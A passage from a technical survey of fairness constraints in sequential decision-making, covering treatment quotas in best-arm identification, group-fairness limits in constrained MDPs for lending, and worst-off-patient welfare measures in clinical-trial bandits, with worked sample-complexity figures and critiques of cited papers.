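where $R_q(x)$ is the rate at which evidence builds up per trial in subgroup $x$ under the best allowed split. A higher rate means a shorter experiment.

With several subgroups, this bound is too low. For ten subgroups of equal size and difficulty, it gives the same number of trials as for one subgroup. But each subgroup receives only a tenth of the people, so the experiment needs about ten times as many trials. The paper's theorem that its algorithm matches the lower bound as $\delta$ shrinks therefore cannot hold in general for more than one subgroup.

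The paper also proves that the quotas reduce $R_q$ by a factor of at most $1/q_{\min}$, and remarks that a larger $q_{\min}$ makes the experiment longer. Larger quotas leave fewer splits to choose from, so this is correct, except that the length may also stay the same. The remark does not follow from the bound, which falls as $q_{\min}$ rises. With ten treatments, the bound is 100 for a quota of 0.01 and 10 for a quota of 0.10. The bound for the smaller quota can be improved. Equal quotas of 0.01 cannot make the experiment longer than equal quotas of 0.10 do, so they too multiply the time by at most 10.

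The algorithm, F-CTSD, runs much like F-TaS within each subgroup. It stops when the combined risk of error, weighted by subgroup size, is low enough. This weighting can leave small subgroups unprotected. If $\delta$ is 5 percent, the paper's accuracy requirement would allow an algorithm to name the wrong treatment every time for a subgroup with 4 percent of the population.

A stricter requirement is that the learner be right about all subgroups at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. Ding, Gao and Zhao (2025), in *Stopping Rules for Sampling in Precision Medicine*, developed stopping rules for both requirements. Their threshold for the stricter one depends on the number of subgroups only through a logarithm. They also warn that rules that treat the outcome variance as known underestimate the uncertainty and so tend to stop too early in practice. The theory behind F-TaS treats the variance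 as known.

The experiments with F-CTSD are weak evidence. In a synthetic test with ten treatments, ten subgroups and quotas of 0.01, F-CTSD needed 170 trials on average, 5 percent fewer than an algorithm that equally divided the trials left after the quotas. The paper's abstract describes this saving as a reduction in fairness violations. An algorithm without quotas needed 115 trials. The second test used records of COVID-19 clinical trials, with 11 types of treatment and 29 subgroups, and counted a trial as a success if its results had been posted. F-CTSD stopped after 301 observations on average, so in a typical run it cannot have tried all 319 combinations of treatment and subgroup. The paper also reports shortfalls of 0.0124 and 0.0118 for two other algorithms, which is impossible under its definition because a shortfall cannot exceed the quota of 0.01.

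Quotas have a benefit that the number of trials doesn't measure. They help an experimenter who wants to know how well each treatment works, not only which is best. The paper proves that the margin of error for a treatment's average shrinks as its guaranteed number of trials grows, so quotas produce usable estimates even for treatments that an efficient algorithm would soon drop.

### Why the delay stays finite

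In a bandit problem, exact fairness would not make best-arm identification much slower either. Choosing all arms with equal probability is exactly fair, and for $K$ arms it takes at most about $K/2$ times as long as the best split of trials. The cubic delay arises because the learner must also earn a good average payoff while it learns. Exact fairness and a guaranteed minimum share differ much more when actions affect future states, where exact fairness can take exponential time.

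On the earlier chain of 21 states, an exactly fair learner needs 2.1 million steps to reach the end. If each of the two actions instead had a quota of 10 percent in every step, the learner could advance with a probability of 0.9 and would reach the end in 72 steps on average. A quota does not depend on what the learner knows about the actions. Unlike exact fairness, it lets the learner favour an action on a guess, or to find out where it leads, as long as the other action gets its share.

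Russo and Vannella also count trials over the whole experiment, so on a chain that takes 100 advances, the learner can advance 100 times in a row and then choose the other action 12 times to meet a 10 percent quota. If the quota applied at every step instead, the waiting time would still be exponential, although it would grow by only 11 percent for each further state. The learner would then need about 376,000 steps on the same chain.

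Quotas also protect people less in some ways. They would allow two equally good groups to receive 60 and 5 percent of the loans, as long as both quotas were met. A permanent quota would also prevent the lender from becoming near-optimal, unless the tolerance for near-optimality were large. With nine weaker groups that each trail by half a standard deviation and have a quota of 5 percent, the lender would lose 0.225 standard deviations per loan forever. Exact fairness, by contrast, always permits the optimal policy. Quotas are therefore better suited to experiments that end.

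A learner can also run trials without restriction and apply the fairness rule only to the policy it finally chooses. Zhu, Wu and Zheng (2026), in *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations*, look for the policy with the highest average outcome among those whose expected outcome reaches a set minimum in every subgroup. They derive a characteristic time for this problem and an algorithm that matches it as $\delta$ shrinks. In their case study of a large stroke trial, requiring a minimum expected outcome for elderly patients changed which treatment ranked first.

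The learner has to check that the policy it chooses meets the minimum, but it does not have to check every policy it rejects. In one of the paper's examples, a treatment falls just short of the minimum in one subgroup, which would take many trials to establish. The learner can reject it without those trials because its overall average is clearly lower than that of a treatment that meets the minimum. If the chosen policy exceeds the minimum by a margin $m$ in some subgroup, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the characteristic time is at least $2/m^2$. With a $\delta$ of 5 percent, that means at least 424 trials for a margin of 0.1 and about 1,700 for a margin of 0.05.

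## Requiring similar outcomes for groups: the cost of leaving little slack

A quota fixes how often a learner tries each option, regardless of the results. A regulator may care more about the results and want two groups of borrowers to fare about equally well over the years. Group fairness rules enforce this by limiting the gap between the groups' average long-run outcomes.

Unlike exact fairness, a limit on how much outcomes may differ between groups can cost money even when there is nothing left to learn. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) objected in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* that earlier papers, including those by Joseph and colleagues and Jabbari and colleagues, used constraints that the optimal policy always meets. Suppose a bank's applicants are split equally between groups A and B, and the bank earns 0.10 on an average loan to group A but loses 0.05 on one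 to group B. Lending only to group A earns 0.05 per applicant. Exact fairness permits this because it defines merit as the bank's profit. If the two groups' approval rates may differ by at most 0.2, the bank's best policy is to lend to everyone in group A and 80 percent of group B, which earns 0.03 per applicant.

### From a gap limit to a constrained MDP

Wen and colleagues give the bank and the applicants separate rewards. In their loan model, the bank estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. A repaid loan raises the estimate. A default lowers it, and so does a refusal, because being refused damages the applicant's finances. The bank's reward is its expected profit minus a penalty for risk, and the applicant's reward is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal.

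Let $J_A(\pi)$ and $J_B(\pi)$ be the average total reward that members of each group receive under policy $\pi$. A policy is fair if

$$|J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi)| \le c,$$

where $c$ is the permitted gap. Wen and colleagues call this demographic parity. A variant, equal opportunity, compares only the qualified members of each group.

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second quantity, usually a cost, whose expected total must stay within a limit. We can express the gap as a cost by dividing each applicant's reward by their group's share of the population and counting it as positive for group A and negative for group B. The expected total is then $J_A - J_B$, as long as nobody changes group. Limiting the absolute value of the gap takes two constraints, one on $J_A - J_B$ and one on $J_B - J_A$.

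If the bank knows how applicants respond to its decisions, it can find the best fair policy by linear programming, because both its profit and the gap are weighted sums of how often it takes each action in each state. But the best fair policy may have to be random, like the bank's decisions about group B, and in some MDPs no policy is fair. In the loan example, a fair policy always exists. The applicant's reward depends only on the bank's action, so a lottery that ignores everything about the applicants gives both groups the same number of loans on average.

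### Two demands on the final policy

A learner that doesn't know the environment can only estimate the gap, so constrained learning comes in two versions. Both require the final policy to have a value of at least $V^* - \epsilon$ with high probability, where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy that respects the limit. Relaxed feasibility allows the final policy's gap to be as large as $c + \epsilon$, while strict feasibility requires it to be at most $c$.

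As mentioned earlier, the online rates of Liu and colleagues for safety caps are of order

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}$$

episodes, where $\zeta$ is the slack, the largest margin by which any policy can stay within the limit. The strict rate is higher by a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$.

This factor comes from a safety margin. After $K$ episodes, the learner's estimate of the average cost is off by about $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$. To be sure of staying within the limit, the learner plans with a limit tighter by $\Delta$, which must be at least as large as this error.

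Tightening the limit also costs reward. The learner could create a margin of $\Delta$ by taking the best fair policy and replacing it, in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes, with the policy that has the most slack. Each replacement loses at most $H$, so the average loss is at most $H\Delta/\zeta$. Liu and colleagues allow half the tolerance for this, which gives $\Delta = \epsilon\zeta/(2H)$. Setting the estimation error equal to $\Delta$ and solving for $K$ yields

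$$K \approx \frac{4SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

A relaxed learner can loosen the limit by $\epsilon/2$ instead of tightening it. Its estimates then need to be accurate only to within about $\epsilon/2$, so its bound includes neither $\zeta$ nor the two additional powers of $H$.

### Why a strict learner needs more precise estimates

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on slack in general. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved this for discounted MDPs in which the learner has a simulator and can sample the result of any action in any state. For discount factors close to 1 and small enough $\epsilon$, every strict learner needs at least on the order of

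$$\frac{SA\ln(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

samples in the worst case. Their own algorithm matches this up to logarithms, and its relaxed version needs only $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$.

The paper explains the idea with a two-armed bandit, which can be adapted to groups. Suppose a lender can use either a score cut-off, which earns a profit of 1 and has a gap of 0.10 between the groups' outcomes, or a lottery, which earns nothing and has no gap. If the gap can be at most 0.05, the lender should use each for half of its decisions, for a profit of 0.5.

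If the lender can't rule out that the lottery has a gap of 0.01, it can safely use the cut-off for only 44 percent of decisions, since $0.44\times0.10 + 0.56\times0.01$ is about 0.05. An error of 0.01 in the gap therefore lowers its profit by 0.056. If both the limit and the cut-off's gap were half as large, the same error would lower profit by 0.125. In general, an error of $\epsilon'$ lowers the reward by about $\epsilon'/(4\zeta)$ of the highest possible reward. A strict learner therefore has to estimate the gap to within about $\epsilon\zeta(1-\gamma)$ instead of $\epsilon$, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

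In the full proof, one of the $SA$ state-action pairs differs slightly from the others, and the learner doesn't know which, so it has to examine every pair this precisely.

Liu and colleagues extend the lower bound to online learning by noting that anyone with a simulator could use it to run an online learner. But simulating an episode takes $H$ samples, so the argument as printed gives a bound smaller than their rate by a factor of $H$. The missing factor probably comes from the episodic model, which lets the transition probabilities differ at each of the $H$ steps and so gives the learner $H$ times as much to estimate.

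### Halving the permitted gap

If some policy has no gap, as the lottery does, a permitted gap of $c$ leaves a slack of $c$. Halving $c$ then quadruples the strict learning time, and the bound goes to infinity as $c$ approaches zero. The table shows the two rates for 10 states, 5 actions, episodes of 20 loan applications and a tolerance of 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms and counts the limit on the gap as a single constraint.

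| Permitted gap (loans per 20 applications) | Relaxed (episodes) | Strict (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | 400,000 | 40 million |
| 1 | 400,000 | 160 million |
| 0.5 | 400,000 | 640 million |

The relaxed column is constant only because the tolerance is fixed. In the last row, a relaxed learner may return a policy with a gap of 1.5, three times the limit. If a regulator wanted the excess to be at most a tenth of $c$, the tolerance would have to shrink with the limit, and the relaxed time would also quadruple each time the limit was halved. With a permitted gap of 1, the relaxed time would be 40 million episodes, still only a quarter of the strict time.

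Tightening the limit may have little effect on profit once learning is over. For the bank in the first example, reducing the permitted gap from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the best fair profit from 0.03 to 0.0275 per applicant.

The slack can also be smaller than $c$. If every policy has a gap of at least 0.5, a limit of 1 leaves a slack of 0.5, and lowering the limit to 0.75 halves the slack. A one-sided limit, which only forbids group A to do better than group B by more than $c$, leaves additional slack for a policy that favours group B. With such a policy, the slack stays positive even at $c = 0$, so the strict learning time remains finite.

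The strict rate describes the hardest problem for any given slack. In the lender's example, the cut-off's gap shrank with the limit. If that gap instead stays at 0.10 while the limit falls, an error of 0.001 in the lottery's gap lowers profit by at most about 0.01. The learner must still show that some policy has a gap of at most $c$, which takes on the order of $1/c^2$ observations unless it knows such a policy in advance. At $c = 0$, no amount of data can show that two unknown averages are exactly equal, so the learner can only return a policy that is fair by design.

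The group version of the problem adds a constant factor. The rates apply to costs between 0 and 1, and converting the gap between groups to this scale divides the slack by 4 if the two groups are equally large. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, the slack is divided by about 11, and the guaranteed learning time is nearly eight times as long as for equal groups.

### More groups and longer horizons

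Liu and colleagues proved their rates for one constraint, but a two-sided limit on the gap is two constraints. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extended the simulator results to $d$ constraints. Its rate is $d$ times that of Vaswani and colleagues in the relaxed setting and $d^3$ times theirs in the strict setting. The slack is now the smallest margin across all constraints, under the policy that maximizes this margin. For a two-sided limit on the gap, the slack is again $c$ if some policy has no gap.

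Two groups therefore add a factor of 2, or 8 in the strict case. Comparing four groups in pairs takes 12 constraints, which raises the strict factor to 1,728. This is only an upper bound, and Buckley and colleagues suspect the cubic growth is avoidable. An earlier strict algorithm has a factor of $d$ rather than $d^3$, but its rate has an extra power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

A public agency that expects to lend indefinitely may care about the average outcome per step, without discounting. For this case, Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found rates of order

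$$\frac{SA(B+W)}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SA(B+W)}{\epsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}$$

samples from a simulator, under a condition on how much discounted values vary. Here $W$ limits how much a policy's total reward can depend on its starting state, and $B$ limits the expected time before a policy settles into the states it will keep visiting. Both $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ are amounts per step. With 10 states, 5 actions, $B + W = 20$, a tolerance of 0.05 and a slack of 0.1, the formulas give 400,000 and 40 million samples.

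Wei and colleagues also proved that every strict learner needs on the order of $SAW/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples in the worst case. For learners that sample all actions equally often, they proved a bound that contains $B + W$ and so matches their algorithm. Tightening therefore has the same effect without a discount factor.

### Policies that are fair only on average

The algorithms behind these rates solve an ordinary MDP in which each unit of the constrained quantity reduces the reward by a set penalty. They raise the penalty if the resulting policy breaks the limit, lower it if the policy has slack, and solve the MDP again. As the penalty changes, the policies keep switching between breaking the limit and meeting it, so the algorithms return a random mixture of all the policies they have computed.

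The guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole. In the lender's example, tossing a coin for every applicant keeps the average gap at 0.05. If the lender tosses the coin once and keeps the result, it has an even chance of always using the cut-off, which has a gap of 0.10. Wei and colleagues use mixtures of this second kind, drawing one policy at the start and following it from then on.

Liu and colleagues' strict learner returns an equal mixture of the policies it used in all $K$ episodes. Its total cost while learning therefore also stays within the limit, but only because later slack offsets earlier violations. This doesn't help the people affected by the early policies. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy for the final mixture, in which violations count but slack can't offset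 them. Every policy in the mixture then has to respect the limit by itself.

### No unfair policy at any time

A stronger rule requires every policy that the learner uses, from the first episode onward, to keep the gap within $c$. A learner that knows nothing about its environment cannot guarantee this, because whatever it tries first might be unfair. The algorithm in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* therefore starts with a known safe policy, whose gap is at most $c_0 < c$. For loans, this could be lending to everyone, which has a gap of zero. In each episode, the learner takes these steps:

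1. Estimate the worst-case gap of the safe policy. If it exceeds $(c + c_0)/2$, use the safe policy for this episode.
2. Otherwise, find all policies whose worst-case gap is at most $c$.
3. Among these, use the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of profit.

The worst-case gap combines optimism about one group with pessimism about the other. Suppose a policy appears to give group A 12 loans per 20 applications and group B 11, and each figure could be off by 1. In the worst case, group A gets 13 and group B gets 10, a gap of 3. Under a limit of 2, the learner cannot use this policy, although the estimated gap is only 1. Once the margins of error shrink to 0.5, the worst-case gap is 2 and the learner can use the policy. Pessimism about both groups would not give the worst case, because lowering both figures by 1 leaves the gap at 1.

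The learner adds a separate bonus for uncertainty to profit, which makes it favour policies it has little data on. The bonus has to be larger when $c - c_0$ is small, since the best fair policy may still be among those the learner can't yet prove fair.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to $M$ tasks that share the same dynamics but have different rewards, with a gap limit on each. For $G$ groups, their regret on any one task after $K$ episodes is of order

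$$\frac{GH^3\sqrt{S^3AK}}{c-c_0} + \frac{G^2MH^5S^3A}{\min\{c-c_0,\,(c-c_0)^2\}},$$

up to logarithms, where $S$ counts the states within one group. The single-task bound grows in the same way with $H$, $S$ and $A$, but has higher powers of $G$. For small tolerances, the first term determines the learning time, and the average loss falls to $\epsilon$ after about

$$\frac{G^2H^6S^3A}{(c-c_0)^2\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}.$$

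With two groups, a limit of 1, a safe policy without a gap and the other values as in the table, this is about 1.3 trillion episodes, or 8,000 times the strict rate. Much of the difference may come from a loose analysis. For a single constraint and a known safe policy, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier regret bound that corresponds to $S^2AH^6/\epsilon^2$ divided by the square of the safe policy's margin, which gives 32 billion episodes.

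The second term in the regret bound covers the episodes the learner spends on the safe policy. Each episode can lose at most $H$, so dividing the term by $H$ gives the number of these episodes, about $G^2MH^4S^3A/(c-c_0)^2$ when the margin $c-c_0$ is below 1. For one task and a margin of 1, that is 3.2 billion episodes. The number is so high because the learner allows extra room for errors in its estimates of where actions lead. In the single-task algorithm, this allowance multiplies the uncertainty about each step by about $GSH$, which is 400 here.

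This learner's learning time depends on the margin of the safe policy it already knows, even if another policy has more slack. If the safe policy has a gap of 0.5, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.75 halves the margin and quadruples the learning time. The same change would less than double the strict learner's learning time if some policy had no gap.

A long wait does not necessarily mean a large loss, however. The bank in the first example earns 0.025 per applicant by lending to everyone and 0.03 under the best policy with a permitted gap of 0.2. The regret bound allows for losing all the reward in an episode under the safe policy.

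Wen and colleagues had proposed a simpler method for rewards that depend only on the action. The learner chooses actions uniformly at random for a fixed number of episodes, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy that these estimates show to be fair. The length of the random phase grows as $1/(c^2\lambda_0^2)$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest share of time that uniform choice spends on any state-action pair, so exponential delays can return. On the earlier chain of 21 states, with episodes of 21 steps, $1/\lambda_0^2$ is about $2\times10^{15}$. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* also criticises the method because uniform choice is not always fair, for instance when the two groups respond differently to the same actions and their rewards depend on the result.

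### How the methods did in simulations

*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* tests its algorithm on a simulated lender with two groups. The disadvantaged group starts with lower credit scores, and a refusal can lower them further, while the other group's scores do not change after a refusal. The tests set the disadvantaged group at 10, 50 and 90 percent of applicants. In all three cases, the algorithm had almost no fairness violations and its average loss shrank over time. A comparison learner started from the same safe policy and afterwards treated its estimates as exact. It lost much less profit but committed many violations.

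Song and colleagues used a seven-state version of RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer moves along a row of states. Their version had two groups with different dynamics. One task rewarded the swimmer for reaching the far end, and the other for swimming past the third state. The single-task algorithm, trained on the first task, kept the gap between the groups small on that task, but the gap clearly exceeded the limit on the second, although the tasks are closely related. The multi-task version earned a high return on the first task without significantly violating the limit on either.

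For problems with too many states to list, *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* uses neural networks and gives up the exact guarantee. Its method updates one group's policy at a time and limits how much each update can change the gap between groups. The test cases include simulated running robots, with groups that differ in body or surroundings. One group has feet twice the normal size, and another faces ten times the normal friction.

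In a grid example from the same paper, two groups start equally far from a goal, but one moves unreliably. The fair policy sends the reliable group on a longer route so that both take about the same time. This closes the gap by making the reliable group worse off without helping the other, which the paper describes as a limitation of its approach.

### Limits at every step and for many overlapping groups

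Without a safe policy, a learner can at best make violations rarer or smaller over time. This is the approach used with the stepwise constraints mentioned earlier, which compare the groups at each step of an episode. The learning time grows as $1/v^3$ for a target gap of $v$, so halving the gap multiplies the time by eight. Enforcing these constraints strictly could take far longer. An episode of 20 steps has 40 constraints instead of two, so if the strict rate of Buckley and colleagues applied to episodes, its factor of $d^3$, where $d$ is the number of constraints, would rise from 8 to 64,000.

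The number of constraints grows even faster when groups overlap. A policy can treat men and women equally, and two ethnic groups equally, yet still treat women in one of those ethnic groups worse. With $d$ yes/no attributes, there are $2^d$ such subgroups, or 1,024 for ten attributes.

Eaton and colleagues require a minimum total reward for each group instead of limiting the gap between groups. Maximizing the worst-off group's reward leaves every group at least as well off as it would be under any policy with equal rewards, so this rule avoids the problem in the grid example. Their method is a repeated game between a regulator and a learner. The regulator looks for the group furthest below its minimum and raises the weight of rewards in that group's states. The learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the new weights, and can use an algorithm such as E³ to do so.

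The regulator does not have to list all the groups if it can efficiently find the worst-off one. When the learner can list all states, the amount of computation does not depend on the number of groups. For groups defined by intersections of attributes, the method also works with very many states if the learner has an algorithm that solves the ordinary problem. For arbitrary groups in large problems, Eaton and colleagues prove that a simpler version converges, but not that it does so in polynomial time.

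The amount of data need not grow much with the number of groups either, because an accurate model of the transitions is enough to work out how a policy affects every group. Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier relaxed rate of order $S^2A\ln(d/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ for $d$ constraints and small tolerances. Compared with their own rate, it has an extra factor of $S$ but grows only with the logarithm of $d$. With 1,024 constraints, ten states and a $\delta$ of 5 percent, it is about one-thirtieth of theirs.

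## Protecting the people served while the learner is still ignorant

In a clinical trial, each round may be a different patient, and the first patients' losses barely affect average regret. A stricter measure gives more weight to the patients whom the learner serves worst, but optimizing for it can make learning much slower.

### From the average patient to the worst-off one

Let $m_t = \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i_t}]$ be the expected payoff in round $t$, before anyone knows which treatment the patient will get. The power mean of $T$ rounds is

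$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the payoff of the worst round. Sarkar and colleagues write $q = -p$, so a larger $q$ means a stricter rule, and define regret as $\mu_* - M_{-q}$. Every treatment must have a nonnegative average payoff, so doctors must screen out harmful ones beforehand.

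Suppose the best treatment has a payoff of 0.8 and five patients have expected payoffs of 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. For $q = 1$, the power mean is 1 divided by the average of the reciprocals. The reciprocals are 10, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, so their average is 3 and the power mean is 0.33. Shifting 0.1 from one of the better-off patients to the worst-off one would leave the ordinary average at 0.66 but raise the power mean to 0.49.

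| Measure | $q$ | Power mean for the five patients | Patients needed to make up for one bad round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | −1 | 0.66 | 10 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 0.53 | 44 |
| Harmonic mean | 1 | 0.33 | 891 |
| | 2 | 0.22 | 43,000 |
| | 3 | 0.17 | 2.7 million |
| Worst-off round | $\infty$ | 0.10 | no number is enough |

The last column shows how many patients a trial needs before regret falls to 10 percent of the best payoff. It assumes that the first patient can expect 1 percent of the best payoff and every later patient gets the best treatment.

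If only one of 100 treatments works and the learner does not yet know which, no rule can guarantee the first patient more than a 1 percent chance of receiving it. If regret is measured by the worst-off round, it may therefore stay at 99 percent or more of the best payoff, however well later patients are treated.

### Nash welfare adds almost nothing

*Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Nash regret, which is based on the geometric mean. Its algorithm has Nash regret of order $\sqrt{k\ln T/T}$ for payoffs between 0 and 1, so it reaches a tolerance $\epsilon$ after about $k/\epsilon^2$ rounds, as an ordinary learner does. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so Nash regret is at least as large as average regret, and no algorithm can improve much on this rate.

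A plain UCB rule can fail when judged by the geometric mean of patients' expected payoffs. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) describes an example by Barman and colleagues with $T$ patients and two arms, whose average payoffs are 1 and $(2e)^{-T}$. If the rule tries both arms once in a fixed order, one patient has an expected payoff of $(2e)^{-T}$. The geometric mean is then at most $1/(2e)$, or about 0.18, however long the trial lasts.

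Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, avoids this by exploring in random order. It tries every arm once, then draws a new order and repeats until one arm has a convincing record, when it switches to an ordinary UCB rule. During exploration, every patient has the same chance of getting each treatment and so can expect at least $\mu_*/k$. That is enough for Nash welfare, but under a stricter measure the many rounds at $\mu_*/k$ greatly reduce measured welfare.

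### The price of going beyond Nash welfare

For $q > 0$, Sarkar and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the earlier regret guarantee of $\sigma\sqrt{k^{\max(1,q)}/T}$ by more than logarithmic factors and constants that depend on $q$. The learning time is therefore about $\sigma^2k^{\max(1,q)}/\epsilon^2$ rounds, which increases with $q$ only when $q$ exceeds 1. With 100 arms, learning takes about 10,000 times as long at $q = 3$ as at $q = 1$, ignoring those constants.

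The lower bound comes from problems with one good arm hidden among $k$. The good arm's payoff averages $\mu$, the others average 0, and every arm is equally likely to be the good one. Let $s$ be the probability that the learner picks the good arm in a given round, averaged over the good arm's possible positions. The patient's expected payoff is then $\mu s$, and $s$ starts at $1/k$.

To raise $s$, the learner needs information about where the good arm is. A success probability of $s$ requires at least

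$$d_k(s) = s\ln(ks) + (1-s)\ln\frac{k(1-s)}{k-1}$$

units of information. This is 0 for $s = 1/k$, and with 100 arms it is about 1.6 for $s = 1/2$. The other arms all behave alike, so a learner finds out little unless it picks the good one. On average, a round adds at most $\lambda s$ units, where $\lambda = \mu^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A learner that rarely picks the good arm is therefore also slow to find it.

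The power mean penalises every round in which $s$ is small. Such a round adds about $s^{-q}$ to the sum inside the mean, compared with 1 for a round in which the learner is sure to pick the good arm. The learner needs about $2.2/k$ units of information to raise $s$ from $2/k$ to $4/k$. Each round provides at most $4\lambda/k$ units, so this takes at least about $0.55/\lambda$ rounds. Each of these rounds adds at least $(k/4)^q$ to the sum, for a total of order $k^q/\lambda$.

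If $\mu$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{k^q/T}$, this total is of the same order as $T$ and the learner loses a constant share of $\mu$, which gives the lower bound for $q > 1$. For smaller $q$, the ordinary lower bound of order $\sigma\sqrt{k/T}$ is higher, because telling the arms apart takes longer than making up for the bad rounds.

In these problems, the best payoff is itself only of order $\epsilon$. When it is larger, learning can be faster. From an intermediate step in the proof of Sarkar and colleagues' upper bound, the learning time is at most of order

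$$\frac{k^q}{\epsilon}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_*}+\mu_*\Big)+\frac{k\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{rounds}$$

for $q > 1$, again without logarithms. With 100 arms, $q = 3$, $\mu_* = \sigma = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 20 million rounds instead of 100 million. The part with $\mu_*k^q/\epsilon$ does not depend on the noise. It is the cost of the first few patients, whom the learner has to treat before it knows anything, and it can exceed the general rate if $\mu_*$ is larger than $\sigma^2/\epsilon$.

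### Finding a safe arm before the best one

Uniform exploration gives the good arm only a $1/k$ share of the rounds until every arm has enough observations. If each arm needs $n$ observations, exploration takes $kn$ rounds, each with a penalty of up to $k^q$, for a total of up to $k^{q+1}n$. Welfarist-UCB accordingly has a regret guarantee of order $\sigma k^{(q+1)/2}/\sqrt{T}$, so reducing regret to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\sigma^2k^{q+1}/\epsilon^2$ rounds.

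UCB-HARE, the algorithm that Sarkar and colleagues designed to remove the extra factor of $k$, protects patients by finding an "anchor", an arm that is very probably better than nothing. It puts the arms in random order and divides the patients into pairs:

1. One patient gets an arm from a fixed exploration schedule. The schedule lists the divisors of 1, then those of 2, of 3 and so on, leaving out numbers above $k$. It begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 4, so the arm in place $r$ comes up $1/r$ times as often as the arm in first place.
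2. The other patient gets the anchor, which is the arm whose confidence interval has the highest lower end, provided that this end is above zero. If there is no anchor yet, this patient also gets the scheduled arm.
3. A coin toss decides which of the two patients comes first.

Without the coin toss, every second patient would know in advance that they would bear the risk. Once the algorithm has an anchor and enough observations of every arm, it switches to an ordinary UCB rule. If the confidence intervals are correct, every arm it picks from then on is at least half as good as the best.

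If the learner knew $n$, it could simply test the arms one after another. But $n$ depends on the best payoff, which it does not know. The divisor schedule works for any $n$, because the first $r$ arms have enough observations after about $rn$ pairs, up to a logarithm. By then, the good arm is among them with probability $r/k$, and the learner can use it as the anchor. Expected payoffs therefore rise steadily instead of staying at $\mu_*/k$, and the total penalty is about

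$$n\,k^q\Big(1+\frac{1}{2^q}+\frac{1}{3^q}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^q}\Big).$$

For $q = 3$, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1.21, so almost all of the penalty comes from the period before the first few arms have enough observations.

The learning times below are for 100 arms, a noise level of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. The last column is for Explore-then-UCB, the algorithm from *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (2024). Its guarantee also requires every arm's average payoff to be above a certain minimum.

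| $q$ | UCB-HARE | Welfarist-UCB | Explore-then-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10^4$ | $10^5$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 1 | $10^4$ | $10^6$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 2 | $10^6$ | $10^8$ | $10^{16}$ |
| 3 | $10^8$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{24}$ |

UCB-HARE would violate exact fairness, which requires uniform play until the data can rank the arms. It gives the anchor half of the rounds because the anchor is known to be safe, although an arm with fewer observations may be better. Protecting patients this way therefore conflicts with the rule against favoring a treatment without evidence that it is better.

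### What the simulations show

Sarkar and colleagues compared the three algorithms on 50 arms with average payoffs drawn between 10 and 1,000 and a noise level of 20. Over a million rounds, UCB-HARE's regret fell fastest at $q = 0.5$, 2 and 20. In a second test, five of 200 arms had averages from 200 to 1,000 and the rest had an average of 10. Under Welfarist-UCB, the expected payoff stayed at about 25, the average over all 200 arms, throughout the exploration phase. Under UCB-HARE, it rose in steps as the algorithm found better anchors. The second test was a single run of 5,000 rounds, which the researchers describe as representative.

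Sarkar and colleagues also compared problems with 10 arms and 100 arms, using one arm with an average of 1,000, a group of arms at 950 and the rest at 10. The two algorithms did about equally well at $q = 1$, but UCB-HARE was increasingly ahead at $q = 2$ and $q = 5$. At $q = 10$ and $q = 20$, the regret of both levelled off, since the worst round then determines nearly all of it. The paper attributes the result at $q = 1$ to both algorithms having the same rate there, but by its own comparison the guarantee for Welfarist-UCB is worse by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. The group of arms at 950 may explain this result better, because uniform exploration does little harm when many arms are good.

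These tests support the idea of an anchor more than the exact rate. The last test used a noise level of 1, a thousandth of the best payoff. At that level, the guarantee consists mostly of the term $\mu_*k^q/T$. The term that matches the lower bound would dominate only after at least ten million rounds, ten times as many as the researchers simulated.

### Expected payoffs and actual patients

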